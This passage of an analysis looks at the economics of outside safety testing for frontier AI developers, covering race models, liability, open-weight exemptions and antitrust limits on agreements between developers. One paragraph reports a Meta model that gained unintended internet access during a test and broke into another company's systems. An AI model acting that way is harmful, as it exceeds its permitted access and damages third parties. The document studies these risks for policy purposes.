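The two developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Skipping testing earns each developer 1.1 more whatever its rival does, so both skip and earn 10 each, although each would earn 10.9 if both tested.

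Making the test free would not change the outcome, because a developer would earn 11 by testing alongside its rival but could still get 12 by skipping the test. If testing caused no shift in business, the developer would earn 10.9 by testing, after paying the fee, and 10 by skipping, whatever its rival did. Delay is therefore the obstacle in this example, and the fee hardly matters.

Testing pays as long as the shift is below 0.9. If a two-week delay causes a shift of 2 and a shorter delay causes a proportionately smaller one, a developer would accept a delay of up to about six days, provided the shorter test prevented as many incidents. The proportions are invented but plausible. The shift from a two-week delay is 20 times the testing fee here, and in the earlier illustration a two-week delay postponed or lost $129 million in revenue, about 26 times the cost of the testing programme.

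The example assumes that the developers choose once, at the same time, and can't make a binding agreement, and that customers don't care whether a model has been through outside testing. Its most important assumption is that the test delays the release, which seems to be rare in practice. When testing causes no delay, the shift disappears and testing is worthwhile, which is consistent with frontier developers already using outside testers voluntarily.

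Developers also compete over many releases, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose each developer tests until the other skips, then stops testing permanently. A developer that skips gains 1.1 once but loses 0.9 on every later release. Testing is the better choice if each developer values its next release at least 55% as much as the current one. This works only if each can see whether the other really tested.

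### What race models add

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar choice in a game where two companies race each other. In each round, they choose either safe development, which moves them forward by 1, or unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5. Unsafe development earns more in every round whatever the rival does, just as skipping the test does above. But each unsafe choice adds to a company's risk of losing everything it has earned, including the prize for winning. The race lasts nine rounds on average, so a company that always chooses unsafe development adds to that risk many times.

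*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants' choices depended on their opponent's previous move, and that those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Developers trailing the leaders may therefore be the most tempted to cut testing short. The experiment is only suggestive, because its participants didn't have to consider customers, regulators or reputations.

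These games leave out the harm that one company's accident can do to another. If an accident at either company would drive away customers from both, each test in the two-developer example might also save the rival 1. Both companies would then get 11.9 if both tested, but either could still earn 1.1 more by skipping its own test. The extra saving makes it more valuable for both to test, but it doesn't give either company a reason to test on its own, because the saving goes to its rival.

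Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a model around this problem. Each developer chooses how much of its computing to spend on making its models more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer destroys the future earnings of all. Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the accumulated hazard, a measure of the risk of catastrophe, before a developer would accept it:

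Under a common rule for all developers: *r* = 0.25%

For each of three racing developers: *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = about 8.3%

Here *r* is the monthly cost of waiting for income, *N* is the number of developers, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The formula multiplies the cost of waiting by three because each developer takes into account only a third of the hazard it creates. The rest of the formula is the gain from taking the prize from rivals. A racing developer therefore demands a reduction 33 times as large as the industry would if its developers acted together.

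In Gan's main scenario, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the probability to 6%. If only one developer slowed to that pace, its rivals would slow only partly and the probability would be 57%. Restraint by one company would achieve 27% of what the common rule could.

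These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% starting probability from another group's scenario and set the importance of the prize so that the model reproduced the assumed speed of the race. If the starting probability were 25%, a common rule would reduce it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The model also concerns the pace of research over years, whereas an outside test might delay one release by days.

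Two of Gan's results are still relevant to testing. Raising the share of computing used for safety from 5% to 25% reduces the racing developers' risk from 75% to 53.6%, even though they respond by racing faster. Audits that led to more safety work could therefore reduce risk without slowing anyone down. Gan also concludes that the White House accord will not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up.

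The other result is that with two developers in the model instead of three, each races less hard and the risk falls from 75% to 53%. If testing costs did keep a competitor out, the remaining companies might feel less pressure to cut corners, so more competition may not bring more safety. That is a poor reason to design rules that exclude small firms, since the model leaves out prices and the benefits of competition to customers.

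Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more optimistic about voluntary restraint. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to advance. Once the leader gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the danger is low, both race. At intermediate levels, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When the danger is high enough, racing is no longer stable, because each firm has too much to lose.

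Firms find it harder to keep holding back if their rivals can hide new capabilities until deployment, since a rival could build a lead unnoticed. Embedded evaluators might help if they could confirm that a developer had no secret, more advanced model, because its rivals would have less reason to rush. Outside testing would then reduce the competitive pressure that makes developers reluctant to wait for it.

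### Can testing pay for itself?

Competition does not always reduce safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that legal liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. In the two-developer example, a developer that tests while its rival does not will profit from testing once the benefits exceed 2.1, enough to cover the fee and the lost business. Avoided incidents are worth 1, so customers' trust and lower legal risk would together have to be worth more than 1.1.

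In her argument for trust, Wilson compares AI with aviation and food, which people buy because they expect them to be safe. She noted that in 2024 only 5% of American businesses used AI and 39% of Americans would trust it at work. Anthropic's revenue has grown sharply since then without any general American requirement for outside testing, so the lack of one evidently did not stop businesses from buying. But Anthropic was already using outside testers, so its growth doesn't show that customers are indifferent to testing.

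There is little public evidence that buyers demand outside tests or pay more for models that have passed them, though lawyers are beginning to raise the subject. In *United States*, a summary of new AI safety laws, Tam recommends that companies review their contracts with AI developers for safety and reporting obligations and strengthen their own testing. If many large customers asked for an evaluator's report before signing, a developer that skipped testing would lose sales, which could reverse the shift in the example.

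The savings from avoided incidents are easier to see. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, interrupted OpenAI's training. On 30 September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, disclosed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to *Incumbent Advantage*, the investigation concerns how these companies contain their agents and disclose incidents. A $5 million testing programme would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a $500 million loss by one percentage point, though nobody knows whether a typical programme reduces the risk that much.

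Testing can also cause incidents. Nolan describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model gained unintended internet access because of a setup error by Irregular, the outside company involved. The model then broke into another company's systems. The saving of 1 in the example therefore has to be net of any harm from accidents during testing.

The legal benefits of testing are uncertain for similar reasons. A good test record may help a developer show that it took care, but a report of a problem it failed to fix could be used against it. *Incumbent Advantage* says the FTC also plans to demand testimony from METR, which examined several of the incidents. Developers may show evaluators less if they expect those evaluators to become witnesses.

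How a developer pays external testers can increase the return on its own safety work. Rehse and colleagues propose paying red teamers more for finding new and more harmful failures. A developer that had already fixed the obvious failures would pay out fewer rewards for the same amount of red teaming, so it would have a reason to test thoroughly before the red teamers start.

### Do open-weight developers gain by avoiding tests?

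Developers that release open-weight models may avoid some of the delay their competitors face. Companies can voluntarily submit a model for federal review for up to 30 days before release. Nolan's sources said the system covers closed models and appears to leave out open-weight ones, including those from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. If a review delayed a release by the full 30 days, a company of Anthropic's size would lose or postpone about $277 million in revenue at the 5% rate used earlier. The exemption could be worth much more than any saving on fees, although part of a review could overlap with other release preparations.

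Being left out of testing may also be a disadvantage. Some of the people Nolan spoke to feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Companies that make open-weight models were unsure whether they could submit them for testing. If they can't, a bank or hospital that wants an official review might have to buy a closed model from a competitor.

Open weights do not always mean less testing, as OpenAI's work on gpt-oss showed. Outsiders do not seem to test Chinese developers' models before release. These developers may still run internal tests, but those would not give customers an independent check.

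Once an open-weight model is public, anyone can test it at their own expense. Its developer therefore gets some testing for free, whereas the developer of a closed model has to give outside testers access. But findings made after release come too late to prevent it, and the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. When the danger is serious, testing after release is a poor substitute for testing before it.

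No public evidence shows how much business open-weight developers gain by avoiding tests and releasing earlier. Customers also choose their models because they are cheap and can run on a company's own computers.

Publishing all capabilities research could reduce the pressure to race. In Gan's model, if all developers immediately publish every discovery about capabilities, none can get ahead, so they slow to the pace a common rule would set. Releasing model weights discloses much less than this, and developers usually keep some research private and publish the rest after a delay. Gan leaves out the effect of publication on foreign rivals.

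### Agreements to test and antitrust law

If the two developers in the example could both commit to testing, each would gain 0.9. The White House accord is a step toward such a commitment, and its signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. But the accord is not legally enforceable, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

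A binding agreement between competitors could break American antitrust law. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat a bare agreement to limit output as illegal without examining its effects. They judge restrictions within a legitimate collaboration under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harm. A joint investment in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, would be much easier to defend than a promise to slow down together. A developer can also invite embedded evaluators without making any agreement with its rivals.

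An agreement on which tests to run would not remove the shift of 2 if one company could still finish early and release first. The two developers would need to agree on a minimum testing period, which comes close to agreeing on release dates. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* lists release timing among the subjects that carry more legal risk than sharing information about threats. A minimum testing period is therefore the agreement most likely to solve the problem, but it is also among the hardest to defend in court.

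A lawsuit filed in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026 will test what AI developers can legally say in public. Four chatbot subscribers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow AI development, which they say reduces the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

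The subscribers rely mainly on events of 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for the industry to slow down and leaders of the other three companies publicly supported it. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That statement supports the claim that a company acting alone expects to fall behind its competitors, but it does not establish whether public support for an essay amounts to an agreement. The suit concerns the pace of development rather than outside testing.

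Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies did not need to wait for one, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026).

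Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it could protect the leading companies from competition. Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust enforcement at the Department of Justice, suggested that existing law was adequate but offered to meet with any developer that had a concern.

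Companies have had little official guidance on how far competitors may collaborate. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favours free markets, complains in *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information* that the government withdrew its general guidelines, which dated from 2000, without replacing them. The institute wants new guidelines to protect joint work on AI safety. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz takes a more restrictive view in *a16z Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026), arguing that exchanges of companies' future innovation plans should remain "highly suspect". A timetable for testing an unreleased model could easily reveal such plans.

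Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even beneficial cooperation such as joint safety testing. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Several suggested that developers describe a specific plan to the Department of Justice and ask whether it would object. This could work for a shared test dataset or a common reporting format. But according to Mondaq, such guidance governs only the agencies' own enforcement, so customers could still sue.

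A law requiring every frontier developer to test would make a private agreement unnecessary. In the two-developer example, any penalty for not testing above 1.1 would make testing the better choice whatever the rival did. That is 11 times the testing fee, or $55 million for a $5 million programme. Illinois's fines are far smaller, but its yearly audit need not happen before a release, so companies can comply without falling behind.
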